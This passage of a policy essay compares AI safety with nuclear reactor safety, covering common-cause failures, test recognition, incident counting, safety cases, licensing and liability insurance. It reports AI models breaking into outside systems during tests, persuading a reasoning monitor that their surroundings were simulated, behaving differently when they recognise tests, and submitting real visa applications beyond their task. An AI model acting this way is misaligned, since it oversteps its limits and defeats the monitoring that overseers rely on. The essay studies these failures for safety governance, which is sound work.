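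Developers learn more from gradual release than from a sudden jump, but only if the steps are small and they find the failures of one system before they build the next. Even then, gradual release can't show that a barrier will hold against a system much stronger than any it has been tested against.

### Whether one accident could halt a useful technology

Some people worry more about the reaction to an accident than about the accident. An early 2025 essay in Just Security, an American website on law and national security, warns that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and lead to crippling regulation. It cites a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before.

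These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the accidents. American utilities had stopped applying for construction permits before Three Mile Island, so a comparison of the years before and after the accident may count a decline that had already begun as an effect of the accident. The accident also did not end the use of nuclear power, since the NRC later licensed dozens of reactors that were under construction at the time.

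Halting a useful technology can do great harm. If a country burns coal instead of running a 1,000-megawatt reactor, about 170 more people die each year, assuming the European death rate for coal power. Whether halting AI would do comparable harm depends on how useful and how dangerous AI turns out to be, and anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would welcome a halt.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes a position between these views. He thinks the world must accept some harm from AI in return for its benefits, but not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). This is reasonable if small failures do not become large ones. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI until resigning in autumn 2026, doubts that failures will stay small. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan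 Chronicle, 2026) reports his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error", while the stakes of each failure grow as the technology becomes more capable.

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), calls AI companies hostages of one another, as Rees called the nuclear utilities, because a disaster at one could cause a public backlash that damages them all. This risk gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. But it also gives each a reason to keep small failures quiet, as Soviet officials did after the 1975 accident at Leningrad, and then other companies can't learn from those failures.

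### Greater capability, identical copies and faster change

More capable AI, like a larger reactor, can do more harm when it fails. But a reactor's stock of radioactive material grows roughly in proportion to its power, so the scientists at Brookhaven could estimate how much worse an accident at a large plant would be. There is no such formula for AI. A model twice as good at finding security flaws might do slightly more damage, or it might be the first that can break into a power grid.

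Greater capability can also make a system more reliable, which greater size never did for a reactor. Anthropic recreated the situation in which one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded harmful software to a public website. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This large improvement is not part of a steady trend, because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was unusually bad among its models.

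Yudkowsky and Soares list further differences, most of them between AI and nuclear weapons. A bomb doesn't copy itself, improve itself or make its own plans. They also see one advantage for AI, which is that people who really understood it could choose how it thinks, whereas nobody can change the physics of a reactor. But they believe nobody is close to understanding AI that well. Kraus objects that these comparisons prove little, because one could equally say that nuclear weapons developed from deadly explosives and AI from fairly harmless chat assistants. This was a fair reply when Kraus made it in December 2025, but it is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies.

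Copying matters even at present levels of capability. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and every copy has the model's flaws, so common-cause failures are likely. Suppose a company uses three AI reviewers, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three will miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss one in ten.

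Anthropic's review contains two examples of common causes. Its four incidents involved four different models, but the same outside partner built all the tests, and each time a configuration error left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic also tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the claim. The same false claim would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor.

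The agents at Hugging Face failed in the same way and also worked together. Backup systems in a reactor can share a weakness, but they cannot exchange messages about how to get past the remaining barriers. Engineers calculating the chance of several failures at once must allow for shared causes, and with AI they must also allow for cooperation.

AI developers also replace models within months, whereas the nuclear industry took decades to move between reactor generations. Even so, American plants in the 1960s grew faster than operators could gain experience. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Before anyone noticed it, later models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests by the same partner. Finding the error in January could have prevented those break-ins, just as better use of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse could have prevented the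 accident at Three Mile Island.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the problem as one of control, in which a system must not drift off course faster than people can correct it. Delayed neutrons give people time to correct a reactor. Nothing inherent to AI guarantees a similar delay, but developers could create one by waiting longer between models.

Speed also helps developers fix problems. Engineers needed years to refit the American reactor fleet after Three Mile Island, while a developer can change a model on its own computers in days. But it can't change or recall models that other people have downloaded. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which freely available models like these powered a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to the next) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

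### Systems that may recognise a test

When engineers tested the reactors at Shidaowan by cutting off the cooling, the reactors responded as they would have in a real accident, because a reactor cannot detect that it is being tested. An AI model sometimes can, or at least behaves as if it can, so OpenAI designed its replayed conversations partly to make tests harder to recognise.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 tests. If it behaves the same way in real use, developers can be 95% confident that it acts dangerously less than once in 1,000 times. But suppose it recognises 2,700 of the tests and takes extra care only in those. Then only the other 300 show how it behaves in real use, and developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below one in 100. Developers don't know how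 many tests a model has recognised, so they can't be sure which figure applies.

A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks it is playing a game might do things it would otherwise refuse to do. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had instructions to carry out a simulated attack, and most of them treated the real internet as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore hesitates to draw conclusions about real use from its recreated incidents. However, it found that Mythos 5 continued its attack even when researchers edited the record to include clearer signs that the situation was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

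The attack on Hugging Face was easy to recognise once investigators had the records. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that future agents could hide their tracks better and that companies could play down what happened, so there may be no equally clear warning before it is too late. Better monitoring could offset this, but Cotra's argument is still a serious objection to relying on small failures to learn how to prevent larger ones, because that works only if the small failures remain visible as systems improve.

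### Why AI has no accident rate

AI has no accident rate like the one for reactors, because there is no count of AI accidents and no equivalent of reactor-years to divide it by. Reactor accidents and reactor-years are fairly easy to count, since there are only a few hundred large, licensed reactors and a melted core is hard to dispute.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the number of reported AI incidents cannot replace such a rate. The number can rise because AI becomes more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists report on it more. To separate these causes, analysts would need to know how often people use each system, which companies mostly do not publish.

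Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user to consider suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Using a public database of news reports, they found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase is due to a few reports about large groups of users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI, and not to chatbots becoming thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

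Even Anthropic's unusually thorough review does not establish a clear rate of incidents. Its first search found three incidents, involving six test runs, in about 141,000 records, or one run per 23,500 records. A wider search of 481 million records confirmed seven such runs, or one per 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because the wider search included many kinds of records in which a break-in was very unlikely. Neither rate describes ordinary use, since the models had been told to attack a target and were running without the usual safeguards.

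Analysts must also decide what counts as one accident. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents but could count as one incident, much as Fukushima can count as one accident or three. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a Claude model that was supposed to practise filling in a copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. These could count as 20 incidents or as one, or as none, since the government did not process any of them.

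Many AI incidents never appear in public databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that the databases it used rely on press coverage and so overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that such databases lack the activity logs and technical details investigators need to find a cause. The law fills few of these gaps. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

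Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating trends instead of absolute rates. If recorded harm doubles while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, even if nobody knows the true total. This works only if people report about the same share of incidents over time. That share almost certainly rose after the summer of 2026, when several companies searched their records for the first time.

### How expected harm can rise while failures become rarer

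Without an accident rate, nobody can calculate whether AI is becoming safer, but it is possible to work out how quickly failures would have to become rarer:

expected loss = failures per system × systems in use × loss per failure

Suppose companies run 1,000 AI systems, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure in a year, and a failure costs $1 million on average. They should expect 100 failures and a loss of $100 million. A few years later, the chance of failure has halved to 5%, the number of systems has doubled to 2,000, and each failure costs $10 million. There are still 100 failures a year, but the expected loss is now $1 billion:

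½ × 2 × 10 = 10 times the original loss

A developer could truthfully say that its systems had become twice as reliable even though the total expected loss had grown tenfold. To keep the loss at $100 million, the chance of failure would have to fall to 0.5%, a twentieth of the original. American reactors improved by about that much after Three Mile Island, judging by accident precursors. But that improvement is an average over decades, in a fleet whose reactors had mostly stopped getting larger. If the next generation of AI systems again doubled in number and did ten times the damage per failure, developers would need a second twentyfold improvement, perhaps within months.

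These numbers are invented, and AI might not follow them. Better models could prevent more harm than they cause, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do, and the loss per failure might grow slowly. The formula is also of little use for an accident that nobody survives, because the average loss then depends almost entirely on the probability of that accident, and estimates of that probability range from negligible to nearly certain.

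Early AI systems are most likely less reliable at a given task than later ones but capable of much less harm at their worst. If so, total risk will grow unless developers reduce failures faster than they increase the number and power of their systems. The 2026 incidents provide no evidence that developers are doing so. Newer Claude models misbehaved less often in Anthropic's tests, but the break-ins that year were more serious than anything the company had previously reported about its models.

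## Nuclear safety institutions proposed for AI

Researchers have proposed almost every part of nuclear safety regulation as a model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles and policy reports that study a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. These works cover four problems: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country. Only the work on safety regulation draws mainly on power plants, while the rest mostly concerns nuclear weapons and attempts to control them.

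Critics object that AI is too different from nuclear technology, because it is software with countless uses, private companies develop it, and it changes very fast. Hatz's main finding is that authors often use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from nuclear policies that failed, and cite bold past proposals so that people will consider bold ones now.

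That is a fair defence of the comparison as an aid to thinking, but it doesn't help someone who wants to copy an institution. The copy will work only if AI meets the conditions that the original depended on. Hatz describes the writing on safety regulation as quite optimistic. Some of that optimism may come from how Hatz selected the works, since Hatz excluded those that recommended nothing for AI, and sceptics are less likely to recommend anything.

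In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) says the nuclear model may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. Vermeer is discussing international control, but the conditions also matter within a country, because a regulator has to be able to find AI systems to license them.

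Companies that train the most capable models meet these conditions fairly well, because they need huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and reactors have no equivalent. Nuclear institutions therefore suit these companies much better than the many people who download and alter models.

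### Licensing

An American company may not run a reactor until it has convinced the NRC that the plant is safe enough, so unresolved doubts count against the company. Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil and colleagues, called affirmative safety, that would put the same burden on AI developers, who would have to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance.

This arrangement needs a regulator with the power to refuse permission and a standard for deciding when to use it. The AEC had that power from the start, but it issued reactor permits for about 15 years before finalising general design criteria in 1971. A government could likewise start licensing AI before good standards exist. Its decisions would then depend on officials' judgement, and the Fermi 1 permit shows how easily an agency can set that judgement aside when it wants a project to succeed.

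The United States has no licensing law for AI, but in practice it has something close to licensing. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these measures. The measures show that the government can stop a release, but they don't show what a developer would have to prove to get one approved.

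OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November 2026 and proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit, so the burden of proof would fall on them, as in nuclear law.

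### Safety cases

A developer that has to prove its system is safe could do so with a safety case, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. A safety case is a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones that reviewers can check. For an AI agent, the broad claim might be that it will not damage other companies' computers. The smaller claims might be that it rarely tries to, that its sandbox would contain it if it tried, and that a monitor would stop it if the sandbox failed.

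*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Buhl and colleagues, like other supporters, justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other safety-critical industries. That justification is weak on its own. A reactor's safety case draws on well-tested physics and years of data about how often pumps and valves fail. An AI developer can copy the structure of the argument without having evidence of that quality.

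OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.) OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes nuclear standards of rigour hard to reach.

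*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. The documentation covers the model's training, its sandbox and the monitoring. A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm within a set time, training pauses automatically.

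The automatic pause is a good idea because, like a reactor's automatic shutdown, it spares people from having to make an unwelcome decision under pressure. The dissenting report might also have helped at Davis-Besse, where everyone believed that dry acid was harmless. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants the model, whereas a nuclear safety case goes to a regulator that loses nothing by rejecting it.

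By mid-November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's safeguards under the nuclear term "defense in depth". As in a reactor, whether one cause could defeat several layers matters more than the number of layers.

### Numerical limits on risk

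Nuclear regulators compare a plant's calculated core damage frequency with a target, such as one per 100,000 reactor-years for new designs. Several works in Hatz's review recommend that AI developers or regulators also set acceptable levels of risk in advance, which would prevent a company from quietly relaxing its idea of "safe enough" when a release is due.

Someone still has to choose the number, and a limit that looks strict for one model may be loose for the whole industry. Suppose a regulator allows each new frontier model a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten developers each release three models a year, there will be 300 models in ten years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

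1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300 = about 3%

Checking whether a model meets the limit is harder still. Reactor analysts can combine the failure rates of parts, but nobody has a list of an AI model's parts with known failure rates. A developer also cannot run 100,000 copies for a month and count that as more than 8,000 years of safe operation. The trial would reveal faults that ordinary use triggers, but it could miss a fault that all the copies share and that appears only in an unusual situation. Similarly, decades of running reactors on Japan's coast had not revealed the danger of a very large tsunami.

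Numbers could still be useful for comparing safeguards, which is what probabilistic risk assessment does best. A developer can measure how many staged attacks each of two monitors catches without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. But if release required that chance to be below one in 10,000, whether a system met the limit would at present depend mostly on how optimistic the developer's assumptions were.

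Existing rules rely more on disclosure. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) expects the way the state applies it to influence AI policy around the world. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

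### Peer inspection

INPO, the American utilities' own inspection body, is the nuclear institution AI companies could most easily copy without a new law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on fragile public trust, and the constant threat of action by the regulator.

AI companies clearly also depend on public trust. They face a weaker threat from regulators, and that threat mattered a great deal at Peach Bottom, where INPO's criticism achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. INPO also had an advantage that Trout doesn't list. Most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity only in their own territory, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see their most valuable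 secrets.

Developers have therefore turned to outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models, would work inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on site, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

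This protects trade secrets from rivals, and publication could let outsiders judge the inspections, which they can't do with INPO's because those are confidential. But the assessors don't run frontier AI companies, so they can't say from experience how another developer solved the same problem. The arrangement also lacks the pressure that chief executives put on one another at INPO's meetings.

Six AI companies also signed a wider voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. While the accord remains voluntary, a company that fails an audit faces mainly embarrassment. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

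### Incident reporting

American nuclear plants must report specified events, and analysts then estimate how close each came to damaging a core. The system needs a clear definition of a reportable event, staff who notice when one happens, and someone outside the plant who studies the reports and passes on the lessons.

Definitions are the weakest part for AI. Hatz describes Ortega's recommendation that developers decide in advance which types of event count. This would prevent a company from arguing afterwards that an embarrassing failure did not count, but companies could still choose different definitions. A legal definition can also be too narrow, as Californian officials' reading of the Hugging Face attack shows.

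AI developers should have an advantage in noticing incidents. Operators at Fukushima lost most of their instruments when the power failed, whereas a developer can keep a complete record of what an agent did. OpenAI's September guidelines call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, an investigation of the cause after a serious incident, and a public report. But a complete record is useful only if someone searches it well, and Anthropic overlooked one break-in for months.

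Companies also still decide which of their own incidents are serious enough to investigate and publish. A regulator that received every report could look for patterns across companies, such as several developers using the same faulty test provider.

After Chernobyl, governments signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and they have started to set up ways to warn one another about AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, reports that in 2026 the White House set up an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline can help contain an accident that crosses borders, but only if the country where the accident starts recognises it and chooses to report it.

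### A regulator separate from the promoter

Congress split the AEC in 1974 to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. Several authors in Hatz's review want a single body with a clear mandate to oversee AI through development, testing and use. It would need legal powers, a secure budget and enough experts to challenge what companies tell it.

The American government has not made this separation for AI. The White House arranged the safety accord while pressing companies to move quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has called fears about AI a "panic". He leaves safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

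Expertise may be the hardest condition to meet. A shortage of qualified people was an argument against creating a separate nuclear regulator in the 1950s, and today's AI companies can pay far more than a government agency. A regulator that borrowed its experts from the industry would risk the same dependence on industry that weakened Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident.

Hatz describes a compromise proposed by Stein and colleagues, in which private auditors would check companies' management and security under public supervision, while a public body would itself run the model tests that matter most for safety. This would use scarce government experts where independence is most valuable. Creating the NRC changed little at first, so the compromise would not guarantee quick results.

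### Liability and compulsory insurance

Another way to make companies careful is to make them pay for accidents. In the 1950s, insurers would not cover all the damage a reactor might cause, and utilities would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up layers of funding to pay claims.

The operator must first buy private liability insurance. The government originally promised to pay further claims up to a fixed total, which *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) gives as $560 million from 1959 to 1982. For large plants, Congress later replaced the government's promise with payments from the industry. If an accident exhausts the operator's insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute too. By 2024 the insurance and industry payments together could cover about $16 billion, and Congress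 would have to decide how to handle any claims above that.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the operator's liability as strict, which means victims need not prove negligence. It also describes a similar European system, the Paris Convention, which combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from member states jointly.

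Trout proposes a version for AI that would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability means victims claim only from the developer, which reduces lawsuits and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy.

He makes insurance compulsory partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is much smaller:

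| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost per year | Share of the expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| Liability capped at $200 billion, fully insured | $2 billion | 40% |
| Unlimited liability, fully insured | $5 billion | 100% |

The figures for insurance leave out the insurer's costs and profit. Even with a cap, compulsory insurance gives this developer four times as much reason to be careful. It also turns an uncertain future loss into an annual bill. Trout thinks this matters because the companies that succeed are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk.

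Insurers would also have reasons to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Trout expects them to form a pool, as nuclear insurers did, so they would not have to worry about competitors profiting from their research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the American nuclear pool has been profitable and tries hard to price the risk of each site accurately. But limits on its policies protect it from the largest losses, so its success shows only that insurers can price the part of the risk they cover.

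The main objection to a cap is that it is a subsidy, because the industry receives protection against very large claims without paying for it, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* cites a 1990 economics paper that describes the Price-Anderson limit as a subsidy in its title. The $16 billion available in 2024 is 4% to 7% of the estimated cost of Fukushima, although part of that cost was lost electricity and damage to the plant, which liability insurance would not cover.

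Trout replies that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap far above $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care. The first argument works for the $50 billion developer in the example, but not for a company such as Google, whose parent is worth well over $1 trillion. Google could pay the full $500 billion, so a $200 billion cap would reduce its liability by more than half. The cap should therefore depend on what a developer can pay, which also follows from Trout's principle that it should be well above the company's means.

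Nuclear liability also depends on knowing where the harm came from. Radioactive material from a damaged plant is usually easy to trace, while the cause of an AI accident may be hard to establish. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes liability difficult to assign. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Exclusive liability would suit downloadable models particularly badly, because it would excuse a user who had deliberately removed the safeguards.

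Insurance cannot deal with an accident that leaves nobody to compensate. Trout limits the proposal to losses that insurers could cover and leaves larger losses to governments.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes combining several of these institutions. He wants American law to require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggests making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He would also let the government block training or releases.

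The waiting period has no close nuclear equivalent, but it addresses a problem the nuclear industry had in the 1960s, when utilities ordered large plants before anyone had run one for long. Ninety days is enough to find faults that show up in ordinary use. Anthropic's oldest known break-in of 2026 went unnoticed for more than 90 days, so a wait would achieve little unless someone used it to look for problems.

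Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses building small custom models cannot. In September, Karpf (2026) had raised a related doubt about Amodei's earlier proposals in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should police itself. He agreed that competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

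Sacks's argument about costs is sound for rules that apply to everyone. It is weaker against Amodei's outline, which concerns frontier AI, because most businesses that adapt small models would never train a frontier one. Exempting these businesses carries a risk, since safety advocates warn that people can remove the safeguards from small downloadable models. A wait between models would also delay the leading developer, but it could protect its lead if rivals had to wait too.

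Anthropic's interest in the rules is a good reason for somebody else to write them, but it isn't evidence that the rules are bad. American nuclear utilities also had a commercial interest in INPO, and INPO probably helped make their plants safer. Karpf's doubt is a better argument for an independent regulator than for no regulation.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. The heads of other AI companies have called for limits of their own, but Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

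### Whether regulation would stall AI

Some people fear that heavy regulation would hold back AI, as they believe it held back American nuclear power. The nuclear record partly supports this fear. Rules that changed during construction raised costs, but they were only one of the reasons utilities stopped ordering plants.

A half-built reactor earns nothing during a delay while its owner pays interest, but an AI developer waiting to start its next model can keep selling its current one. If each generation normally takes six months to produce, Amodei's 90-day wait would stretch this to nine months at most and slow progress by up to a third. A licensing process as long as the AEC's reviews in 1970, which took more than 18 months, would be far more damaging, because a model might be obsolete before it was approved.

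If one country slows its AI companies, a rival with weaker safeguards may also take the lead. Utilities did not face this risk. A country that built reactors slowly had less nuclear electricity, but it did not make another country's reactors more dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, and wants to combine slower development with export controls and an agreement with China on safety.

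Regulators can avoid the most expensive nuclear mistake by setting the requirements for a model before its training begins and saving most changes for the next model. They would still need the power to intervene immediately if a serious danger appeared, as the NRC can when a plant lacks adequate protection. New AI models arrive so often that a rule held for the next generation would usually take effect within a year.
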